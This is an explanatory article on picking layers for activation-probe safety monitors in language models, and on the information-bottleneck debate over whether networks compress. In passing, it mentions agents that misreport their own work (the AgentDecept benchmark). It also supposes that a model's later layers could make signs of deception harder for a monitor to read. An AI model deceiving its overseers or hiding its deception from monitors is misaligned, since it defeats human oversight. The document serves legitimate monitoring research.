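# Choosing which layers of a language model to monitor, and what theories of compression can say about it

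## What a probe reads and what compression means

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the internal numbers of a neural network as input and predicts a property of the text the network is processing. Companies that run large language models use probes as safety monitors, for example to flag requests for help with a cyberattack, and researchers train them to detect deception. A language model computes its internal numbers in successive steps called layers. Large language models have from about 20 to over 100 layers, and the builder of a probe must choose which ones it reads. Builders often choose a layer near the middle. This choice is commonly defended on the grounds that the middle layers compress the input, dropping the wording and keeping the meaning. Researchers have argued since 2017 over whether networks compress at all, partly because "compression" refers to three different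 quantities and partly because of how those quantities are measured.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called the token's embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer computes an update to each token's vector and adds it to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

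Each layer has two parts, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) and a set of attention heads. The MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. An attention head moves information from the residual stream of one token into that of another. In models that generate text from left to right, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. Activations are the numbers computed at a given layer for a given input. In most work on probes, these are residual stream vectors. To compare models of different sizes, researchers give a layer's position as its relative depth, which is its number divided by the total number of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers, so its layer 48 has a relative depth of 0.5.

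### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers. They attached a separate linear classifier to every layer and trained each one to predict what the image showed. For a yes-or-no property the formula is

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations. The probe measures how far h lies along that direction, and the points where p = 0.5 form a flat boundary between "yes" and "no".

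To train the probe, the builder runs labelled texts through the model, saves the activations at the chosen layer, and adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy. This is the average penalty over the examples, where the penalty is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. The language model stays unchanged. As Alain and Bengio point out, the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A weak result is therefore almost always due to the activations or the training data rather than an unlucky training run.

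A monitor has to combine the scores of a text's many tokens into one. The simplest way is to average w · h over all tokens, as the baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) does. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that misreport their own work, instead scores every token the agent wrote and keeps the maximum. The builder then sets a threshold τ, and the monitor raises a flag whenever the score exceeds it. This takes very little extra compute because the model already has to compute h to answer the user. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that probes use about a million times less compute than language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

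### Scoring a probe

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes for reasoning errors, uses this definition. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on any threshold, so it is convenient for comparing layers.

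A monitor in use has a threshold, and most of its traffic is harmless, so builders also report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. They set τ so that, say, 1% of negative examples raise a flag, and count the share of positives that do. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, and reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on test data unlike the training data. At 1% false positives, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. In a million conversations of which 1,000 are high-stakes, a probe with those rates would raise about 430 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a check that uses more compute. Because the two scores can differ this much, the layer with the best AUROC may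 not be the best one at the threshold the monitor will use.

### Why the builder has to choose

A probe's weights fit the activations of the layer it was trained on. A few layers later, the model has added other information to the residual stream, and the same weights may no longer point in a useful direction. Reading all layers at once avoids having to choose one, but it multiplies the activations to store and the weights to learn. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many inputs can memorise its training examples.

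Researchers choose the layer in different ways. Kramár and colleagues take one fixed layer from the middle of the model. Zhang and colleagues read layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model. McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a relative depth of 0.39. They chose it by cross-validation, which means they trained on part of the data, scored on the rest, and rotated the parts. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* describes a full layer sweep, which trains a probe at every layer and keeps the layer with the highest mean AUROC over five such rotations for the later stages. A sweep is a sound method as long as the labelled examples resemble what the monitor will meet. Often they don't, because real cases of deception by a deployed model are scarce. A theory would be useful if it picked the layer without labels, or picked one that performed better on new data.

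### Entropy and mutual information

The theories on offer mostly come from information theory. The entropy of a quantity Y is the average uncertainty about its value,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|T) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once T is known, and the mutual information is the difference:

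I(Y;T) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

It is zero when Y and T are independent. The definition puts no limit on the computation needed to get from T to Y.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that a probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information. No probe can have a cross-entropy below H(Y|T), so H(Y) minus the probe's cross-entropy is at most the mutual information. In the paper's English data, the part of speech of a word (noun, verb and so on, 16 classes) has an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT, a language model from 2018, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations hold at least 3.38 bits about the part of speech. Because a better probe can only raise the bound, the paper concludes that anyone who wants to know how much information is present should use the most powerful probe available, although many researchers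 prefer simple ones.

### What a later layer can and cannot hold

A network computes each layer from the one before. Anything that can be worked out from layer 20 can therefore also be worked out from layer 10, by running the ten layers in between first. The data processing inequality states this formally. If X is the input and T₁ and T₂ are the complete activations of an earlier and a later layer, then

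I(X;T₂) ≤ I(X;T₁)

and the same holds for the information about any label Y of the input. Taken whole, a layer cannot hold more about the text than an earlier layer did.

Later layers of a transformer apparently hold as much information about the input as earlier ones. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors, and derived from this that its activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved a similar property for left-to-right transformers with smooth activation functions and randomly drawn starting weights. In these models, two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token with probability one, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared billions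 of pairs of prompts in six language models and found no collisions. The proof does not cover rounding to low precision or activation functions with a kink. Where it applies, H(X|T) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(X) at every layer, so I(X;T) cannot be used to choose which layer to read.

The inequality applies to whole layers, but many probes look at single tokens, and a single token can gain information with depth. At the start, the vector for "love" holds only the word and its position. The word is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love", but the vector can reflect that role only after attention has brought in the neighbouring words. This doesn't break the inequality, because the token's new vector depends on the whole previous layer, not just on its own previous vector.

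Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, tracked this layer by layer. They sorted the vectors of 5 million tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much a vector's cluster reveals about the original word. In a model trained to predict the next word, that information fell with depth, while information about the next word grew. In a model trained to restore masked words, information about the original word fell and then recovered in the top two layers, which would be impossible for whole layers with all positions taken together. The clustering ignores fine differences between vectors, so these curves describe the coarse arrangement of the activations, and the exact mutual information might barely change. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) points to the same inflow from context.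 It estimates the entropy of single-token activations in Llama 3.2-1B from 262,144 text samples and finds that deeper layers carry more information at a given position.

### Why probes improve with depth anyway

Inflow from other tokens cannot fully explain why probes improve with depth, because probes that have access to an entire layer improve too. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. The probe's error was 0.99 at the input, 0.77 about halfway and 0.31 after the last block. Part of this drop occurred because they pooled each channel over the whole image to keep the probes small, which left 3 numbers at the input and 2,048 at the end. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks of equal width, where the probe's input stayed the same size. In a small network for handwritten digits, the layers cut a linear probe's error from 8%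 to 2% before the network was trained.

Alain and Bengio's explanation is that the probes measure how easy the information is to use. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains the same information, but a person facing a lion couldn't read it in time to react.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. Let V be a set of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. H_V(Y|T) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach (or approach) when it receives T, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without T. The usable information is

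I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing the data can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this does not violate the data processing inequality, because decryption creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use.

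Usable information is also much easier to measure than mutual information, which is hard to estimate reliably when the vectors are long. Xu and colleagues prove that for a restricted family, such as linear predictors with bounded weights, the error in estimating usable information shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

Pimentel and colleagues subtract the same two terms and interpret the result as a bound on mutual information. In their Basque data, a probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, while a probe on fixed word vectors, which ignore the sentence, left only 0.29. The true mutual information with the part of speech cannot be lower for BERT than for the word vectors, because a word in context determines the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the anomaly to limited training data. They also call on others to give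 a rigorous account of "ease of extraction", and note that Xu and colleagues may already have done so. The question is simpler for a monitor than for linguistics, because the builder has already chosen a linear probe and so needs to measure only the information that a linear probe can use.

### A worked example

The smallest case where the two quantities differ has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal.

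| x₁ | x₂ | Label | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | Product x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

A linear probe on the two bits outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. The score in the fourth column classifies every row correctly except the last. No choice of w₁, w₂ and b classifies all four correctly. The two middle rows require w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The first and last rows require b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0 and so contradict the middle rows.

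A layer can add the product of the bits as a third coordinate using one ReLU unit, since max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals x₁x₂ when both inputs are bits. The score in the last column uses this coordinate and classifies all four cases correctly.

The mutual information with the label is 1 bit both before and after the new layer, because the label has an entropy of 1 bit and the two input bits determine it completely. The information usable by a linear probe rises from 0 to 1 bit. It starts at 0, even though a linear probe can get three of the four cases right, because the lowest cross-entropy on the raw bits comes from ignoring them and always answering p = 0.5. Every linear probe on the raw bits has an AUROC of 0.5, and with the product a linear probe can reach 1. A layer sweep on this toy network would therefore show a sharp jump at the new layer, even though that layer adds no information about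 the input.

### Three things called compression

In the debate that began in 2017, compression means that the mutual information I(X;T) between the input X and a layer T falls during training. The claim was that networks first fit their labels and then go through a long compression phase. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, object that I(X;T) is either constant or infinite in common deterministic networks, so the reported changes must come from the estimator, the procedure that computes it from samples.

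In work on language models, "compression" more often means low matrix-based entropy at some depth. To compute this entropy, one takes a set of activation vectors, finds the share λᵢ of their total squared length that falls along each principal direction, and calculates −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ. The entropy is 0 if all the vectors lie along one line, and log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, if they spread evenly over 100 directions. *Layer by Layer*, a 2025 study of intermediate layers, describes a dip in this kind of entropy in the middle layers of many models as an information bottleneck.

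Other researchers measure intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions needed to describe the activations near a point. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two even though it occupies three-dimensional space.

These quantities can change independently. If vectors are spread evenly over 100 directions, multiplying one coordinate by 1,000 lowers the matrix-based entropy from 6.6 bits to about 0.002. Dividing that coordinate by 1,000 undoes the change, so no mutual information is lost. The intrinsic dimension is strictly still 100, although an estimate from few samples may be lower. Points along a single curve that winds through all 100 directions have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have a high matrix-based entropy. A layer that keeps only the sign of each coordinate merges many inputs and destroys mutual information, but its output can still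 spread evenly over every direction.

None of the three definitions involves a label. The XOR layer made its label readable without losing any information about the input, and a layer could also compress its activations into a few directions that don't encode deception. Compression would justify reading a middle layer only if it preserved the property the monitor is meant to detect, in a form that a linear probe can use.

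## The small tanh network that first showed a compression phase

The claim that networks compress their input during training began with an experiment on a network of about 40 artificial neurons. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem trained it to sort 12-bit patterns into two classes and estimated how many bits of information each layer held about the pattern as training went on. The estimates rose at first, then fell for thousands of passes through the data. They saw this decrease as support for a theory Tishby had worked on since the 1990s. Later that year, another group repeated the experiment with a different activation function, and the decrease disappeared from the hidden layers.

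### The information bottleneck objective

Let X be an input, Y its label and T some representation of X, such as a layer. Tishby and colleagues proposed in *The information bottleneck method* (1999) that the best T is the one that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the number of bits T keeps about the input, and the second is the number it keeps about the label. β sets how much weight each bit about the label gets.

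For example, the roll of a die carries log₂ 6, or 2.58, bits. Let the label be whether the roll is even, which carries 1 bit. A representation that keeps the exact roll scores 2.58 − β, one that keeps only "even" or "odd" scores 1 − β, and one that keeps nothing scores 0. Lower scores are better, so it is best to keep only "even" or "odd" if β is above 1, and nothing if β is below 1. Statisticians call "even or odd" a minimal sufficient statistic here, because it keeps all the information the roll carries about the label and as little else as possible.

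Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the objective to neural networks. They represented each layer as a point in the information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. By the data processing inequality, the points can only move left and down from the input to the output. The objective also sets a maximum I(T;Y) for each value of I(X;T), and these maxima form a curve that no layer can cross. Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested that a good network has layers close to this curve.

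They also gave a reason to expect compressed layers to generalize, meaning to work on examples outside the training set. Someone who estimates I(T;Y) from n training examples can overestimate it by an amount of order

K|Y| / √n

where |Y| is the number of labels and K is the effective number of values that T can take, roughly 2 to the power I(X;T). A layer that keeps 12 bits about the input has a K of 4,096, and one that keeps 6 bits has a K of 64. Each dropped bit halves K, which tightens the bound as much as four times the data would. Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that compression is necessary for generalization.

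The bound doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it limits only the worst-case error, and a layer with a large K may still do well. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023), which proves newer bounds based on I(X;T), describes controlling this quantity as one way to control performance, but not a necessary one. In 2015, the theory also had no accompanying measurements, and the path that Tishby and Zaslavsky drew through the information plane was hypothetical.

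### The 2017 experiment

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) uses a task small enough to list every input. Each input is a pattern of 12 binary values, one for each of 12 points spread over a sphere. There are 4,096 equally likely patterns, so an input carries 12 bits. The label depends only on features of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere rotates. Grouping the patterns that are rotations of each other gives 64 groups, so a layer needs at most 6 of the 12 bits to keep everything relevant to the label. The label itself carries about 1 bit.

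The network had fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Its activation function was tanh, which is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The output layer used a similar function. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples. They did not penalize large weights or use any other method to prevent overfitting. They repeated the training 50 times, each time with new starting weights and a new random sample of the patterns. In the main experiment, each sample contained 85% of the patterns.

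To estimate the information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each neuron's output with its bin. T was the list of bins for a whole layer. The same input always gives the same list, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T). This estimate therefore depends only on how often each list occurs over the 4,096 patterns.

Training ran for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). In the first few hundred, the fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. For most of the remaining epochs, the compression phase, I(X;T) slowly fell while information about the label mostly stayed the same or grew. All 50 networks followed similar paths through the information plane. The layers nearest the output compressed first and fastest, and a first hidden layer of 12 neurons lost almost no information about the input.

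Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall to the randomness of the training method. At about 350 epochs, the average gradient (the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the error) became smaller than its fluctuations from batch to batch. They called the period before this point drift and the period after it diffusion. They argued that during diffusion the weights move randomly among settings that keep the training error low. This movement maximises the entropy of the weights, and in their account it also maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once T is known. Because H(X) is fixed, I(X;T) must then fall. They believed this process largely explained the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

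One of their own results fits this badly. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, about 200, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed the overfitting largely to compression. They found the same two phases with an unrelated labelling rule. On a larger task, recognizing handwritten digits, they examined only the gradients and did not estimate the information. They wrote that the finding still needed verification on larger problems.

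### The same network with ReLU

In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested three claims: that training has a fitting phase and a compression phase, that compression causes generalization, and that random gradients cause compression. They concluded that none holds in general. They presented the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and published an updated journal version in 2019.

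They first ran the original code and reproduced the compression phase. Then they replaced tanh with ReLU in every layer except the output. Because ReLU has no upper limit, they waited until training ended and then divided the range between the smallest and largest activations seen during training into 100 equal bins. I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still generalized well. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note in their summary that only the output layer, whose activation function levels off at both ends, compressed.

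The difference also appeared in a larger network trained on handwritten digits, with layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons. For this network, Saxe and colleagues replaced binning with an estimator that assumes a little Gaussian noise on each activation. They also tried two more activation functions on the original task. Softsign, which levels off at both ends more gradually than tanh, produced modest compression, while softplus, a smoothed ReLU, produced none.

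Saxe and colleagues traced the compression to saturation, where tanh flattens out. Training starts with small weights, which keep each unit in the range where tanh is close to a straight line. A network whose units are all linear can compute only linear functions, so the weights have to grow before the network can learn anything else. Large weights push the outputs towards −1 and 1, where many different values fall into the outermost bins. For a single tanh unit with a normally distributed input, Saxe and colleagues calculated exactly how much information the binned output carries about the input. As the weight grows, this information first rises and then falls towards 1 bit.

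Saturation does not explain every result. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image networks, even when they use tanh. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which fits the bins to the activations, reports compression in some ReLU networks but not in others.

### Why the measured number depends on the bins

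Neither tanh nor ReLU networks contain bins, and without bins the mutual information is either infinite or constant, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy objected.

The information that a unit's output carries about the input is generally infinite if the inputs are continuous. If the output is spread evenly over its range and we divide that range into m equal bins, the binned output carries log₂ m bits of information about the input, which is 4.9 bits with 30 bins, 6.6 with 100, and 32 with the roughly 2³² values of a 32-bit number. This amount grows without limit as the bins get finer, because the input determines every digit of the exact output, and a real number has infinitely many digits.

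If the inputs form a finite set and no two share an activation vector, the mutual information between the input and a layer is constant and equals H(X), as in the transformers that Nikolaou and colleagues studied. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, explain that tanh networks with randomly drawn weights almost always give different inputs different activation vectors, so the true value in the 2017 experiment is 12 bits before, during and after training. They also explain that binning limits the estimate to d × log₂ m bits for a layer of d neurons with m bins each. For two neurons with 30 bins each, the estimate can therefore reach at most about 9.8 of the 12 bits, whatever the network has learned.

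A single tanh unit is enough to produce a compression phase. Suppose the unit multiplies each of eight equally likely inputs (±0.25, ±0.5, ±0.75 and ±1) by a weight, then applies tanh. The eight outputs differ at any nonzero weight, so the true mutual information is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. To estimate it, the outputs are sorted into 30 equal bins from −1 to 1, each about 0.067 wide. At weight 1, the positive outputs are 0.245, 0.462, 0.635 and 0.762, and the negative ones mirror them. All eight fall into different bins, so the estimate is 3 bits. At weight 20, the smallest positive output is tanh(5) = 0.99991, so all four positive outputs share the top bin and all four negative ones share the bottom bin. The estimate falls to 1 bit, although the map is still one to one.

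A ReLU unit merges all four negative inputs, because it outputs 0 for each of them. It outputs 0 with probability 1/2 and each of four other values with probability 1/8, so its entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 4 × 1/8 × 3 = 2 bits. If the 30 bins range from 0 to the unit's largest output, the five values fall into five different bins at weight 1 and at weight 20, so the measured information is 2 bits in both cases.

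Other bins give other answers for the same units:

| Unit | Position of the 30 bins | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 | Weight 20 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | Equal, from −1 to 1 | 2 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| tanh | Equal before tanh is applied, from −50 to 50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| ReLU | Equal, from 0 to the largest output at that weight | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
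| ReLU | Equal, from 0 to 20 at every weight | 0 bits | 0.81 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The measured information in the top row rises and then falls, as it does for a layer in the 2017 experiment, though this unit has no label to learn and no random gradients, only a growing weight. If the bins are instead equal in width before tanh, they become narrower near −1 and 1 after it, and the measured information rises with the weight. When Saxe and colleagues used bins of this kind on the full tanh network, the compression disappeared from most layers.

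They also tried the computer's own bins, the steps between the numbers it can represent. At this precision, most layers kept 12 bits of information throughout training. The last and smallest layers of the tanh network lost some information near the end, when their outputs came so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded different outputs to the same number. The same would happen to the single tanh unit at weight 20, whose outputs for the inputs 0.5, 0.75 and 1 all round to exactly 1 in 32-bit numbers.

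Binning also removes two properties that had made mutual information attractive for comparing layers, the data processing inequality and independence of scale. Geiger (2020) points out that estimates for successive layers need not obey the inequality, so a later layer can appear to hold more information about the input than an earlier one. To see the dependence on scale, suppose one linear network multiplies its input by 10 and then by 0.1, while another multiplies by 1 both times. They compute the same function and make the same errors on new data. But if we assume a normally distributed input of variance 1 and noise of variance 1 on the middle value, the formula ½ log₂(1 + w²), where w is the first weight, gives 3.3 bits for the first network and 0.5 bits for the second.

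The binned estimate still measures how tightly the activations cluster relative to the width of a bin, and this clustering affects what a linear probe can detect. At weight 20, the tanh unit's outputs for positive and negative inputs differ by almost 2, the full width of its range, so a probe can easily tell them apart. Its outputs for 0.25 and 1 differ by only 0.00009, so a probe would need a weight of about 11,000 to turn that gap into a difference of 1 in its score. A probe with limited weights therefore has practically no use of the input's size, even though the unit still preserves it. Another layer could undo the clustering, and an estimate of I(X;T) from fixed bins would count that as new information.

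### The reply on OpenReview

In 2017, while the paper by Saxe and colleagues was under review at ICLR, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded on OpenReview, the website where ICLR publishes submissions and reviews and anyone can comment. Lorenzen and colleagues give the title of the post as "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". In it, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases.

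Saxe and colleagues responded with two more estimators, the one with Gaussian noise and one based on the distance from each activation vector to its nearest neighbours. Both showed compression in tanh layers but not in ReLU layers.

Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), gives the technical objection in more detail. Saxe and colleagues had used a single range of bins for all layers and epochs, wide enough for the largest activation. Activations in a ReLU network vary greatly in size between layers and over training, so the small ones fall into very few of these bins. Shwartz-Ziv argues that the bins, or the assumed noise, must fit each layer at each point in training.

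The bottom row of the table gives this objection some support. With bins fixed from 0 to 20, the ReLU unit appears to gain 2 bits as its weight grows, although its true information never changes. Part of the steady rise that Saxe and colleagues measured may have the same cause. The two extra estimators do not remove the problem, since both assume equal noise at every epoch. But the ReLU unit does not compress with bins that adapt to it either, because its measured information then stays constant.

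Saxe and colleagues reply that choosing the bins or noise is a separate problem from improving the estimator. A better estimator gets closer to the right answer for a given amount of noise, but there is no right amount to assume for a network without noise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had recognised part of this difficulty in their 2017 paper. They wrote that mutual information is insensitive to the complexity of a function without noise, and proposed adding a little noise to fix this. They added noise to the labelling rule but not to the hidden layers.

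### Networks that generalize without compressing

To test the link between compression and generalization without binning, Saxe and colleagues used deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. When the inputs to such a network are normally distributed, the outputs of every layer are too, so a formula gives the mutual information exactly for a stated amount of assumed noise. A "teacher" network generated the training data by applying fixed random weights to the inputs and adding noise, and a "student" network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units learned to imitate it.

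The student did not compress, and it generalized well. In another run, Saxe and colleagues matched the number of training examples to the number of inputs, which is known to cause heavy overfitting. The student overfitted badly, again without compressing. The two runs had similar curves for I(X;T) but very different errors on new data. They also trained the original tanh network on 30% of the patterns, and it compressed substantially while overfitting. A network can therefore generalize well or badly whether or not it compresses, which refutes the claim that compression is necessary for generalization and shows that it isn't sufficient either. These results leave open whether the two tend to occur together in practice.

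To test whether random gradients cause compression, Saxe and colleagues trained the networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every update from all the training examples at once and so has no randomness after the starting weights are chosen. The tanh network compressed about as much as before, and the ReLU network again did not. The change from drift to diffusion also occurred in networks that never compressed, including ReLU and linear ones. Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Diffusion may spread the weights widely over many training runs, but this does not mean that the network from any single run leaves much uncertainty about its input. Tishby still credited noisy gradients with compression in a talk in March 2018, and Shwartz-Ziv's thesis repeats the explanation.

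Their most relevant experiment for choosing a layer gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the label and 70 were irrelevant. The network's total information about the input showed no compression phase, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while it was still fitting the other 30. A network can thus make some of its input harder to recover without any drop in total information. If a language model treats signs of deception as irrelevant to predicting the next token, its later layers could make them harder to read in the same way, and a curve of I(X;T) against depth would not show this to someone building a monitor.

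## Later measurements with adaptive bins, added noise and exact counts

After the exchange over ReLU networks, the measured information still depended on the experimenter's choice of bins or assumed noise, so several groups tried to remove that choice. Some built better estimators, and others changed the network so that its mutual information with the input has a definite, informative value. Most groups found compression in tanh networks and little or none in the hidden layers of ReLU networks, though the better estimators did find some there. The groups also clarified what a fall in estimated information measures.

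### Estimators that adapt to the activations

*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* addressed the criticism that a single range of bins cannot suit a whole ReLU network. The largest activation differed by up to a factor of 100 between layers and epochs, so the study set new bins for every layer at every epoch. It placed the boundaries so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. A second estimator, which assumed Gaussian noise that grew with the largest activation in the layer, gave similar results.

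The study trained the small 2017 network from 50 random starts for each activation function. With ReLU, some runs compressed first and then gained information, some only gained it, and some hardly changed. The average over all 50 was nearly flat. Tanh networks compressed the most, but networks using three functions without an upper limit (ELU, Swish and a shifted softplus) also compressed on average. A penalty on large weights made the ReLU networks compress strongly, and their accuracy on test data kept rising. Across runs, compression correlated significantly with accuracy in the output layer but not in the hidden layers.

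These bins remove the effect of scale but also discard the distances between activations, because a value's bin depends only on its rank among the layer's activations. With eight such bins, the measured information for the single tanh unit with eight inputs described earlier is 3 bits at every weight, so its compression phase disappears. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, calls the results from these bins particularly difficult to interpret, because the bins are narrowest where the activations are densest.

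Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018), in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs*, proposed an estimator called EDGE. It divides the input and activation spaces into small cells, randomly assigns the cells to a limited number of buckets, and counts how often each pair of buckets occurs together. It repeats this with several cell widths and combines the results so that the largest errors cancel. Noshad and colleagues applied it to the handwritten-digit network in which Saxe and colleagues had found no compression with ReLU. On average over 20 random starts, every hidden layer showed some compression with both ReLU and tanh.

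EDGE provably converges quickly to the true mutual information if there is a limit on how strongly the two variables depend on each other. A noiseless network with continuous inputs breaks this assumption, because the true value is then generally infinite. In that case, EDGE's estimate depends on the width of its cells, much as a binned estimate depends on its bins. Its result for ReLU therefore does not show that Saxe and colleagues estimated the same quantity badly.

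### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added a small Gaussian random number to the output of every hidden neuron, so that each layer computes from the noisy values of the layer before. Saxe and colleagues had assumed noise only for the measurement. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that when the noise is part of the network, the mutual information is a meaningful property of the network itself.

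Noise makes this quantity finite because it limits the precision of the output. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the digits from about the third decimal place onwards are practically random and reveal almost nothing about the input. For the first hidden layer the formula is

I(X;T) = h(S + Z) − h(Z)

where S is the layer's output before the noise, Z is the noise, and h is the version of entropy for continuous quantities. The second term stays the same throughout training. The information can therefore change only through the first term, which grows as the outputs for different inputs move apart.

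Suppose a neuron receives one of two equally likely inputs. If their outputs differ by six standard deviations of the noise, the noisy output carries 0.99 bits about which input it was. This falls to 0.49 bits at two standard deviations, 0.16 at one, and zero when the outputs are identical. With many inputs, the mutual information is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that remain distinguishable under the noise.

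Goldfeld and colleagues demonstrated this with a single tanh neuron and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belonged to one class and 3 to the other. The weight started at zero, so all four outputs coincided and the information was 0 bits. As the weight grew, the outputs separated, and four fully distinguishable outputs would carry 2 bits. Then tanh levelled off and the three outputs of the first class merged one after another, at around 1,000 and 10,000 epochs. Once all three have merged, 0.81 bits remain. With more noise, the three outputs were never distinguishable, so the information only rose. Whether this neuron shows a compression phase depends on the amount of noise, even though its outputs cluster in the same way.

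The 2017 network behaved similarly. With tanh and a noise level of 0.005, the information in its fifth layer rose until epoch 28 and began to fall around epoch 80, when the activations started to cluster. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the weights from growing, the clusters and almost all of the compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. The ReLU version hardly compressed, because some activations gathered at zero while others kept spreading out above it. Saturation is not the only possible cause of compression, since a purely linear version also compressed as its narrow layers squeezed the inputs into a few clusters.

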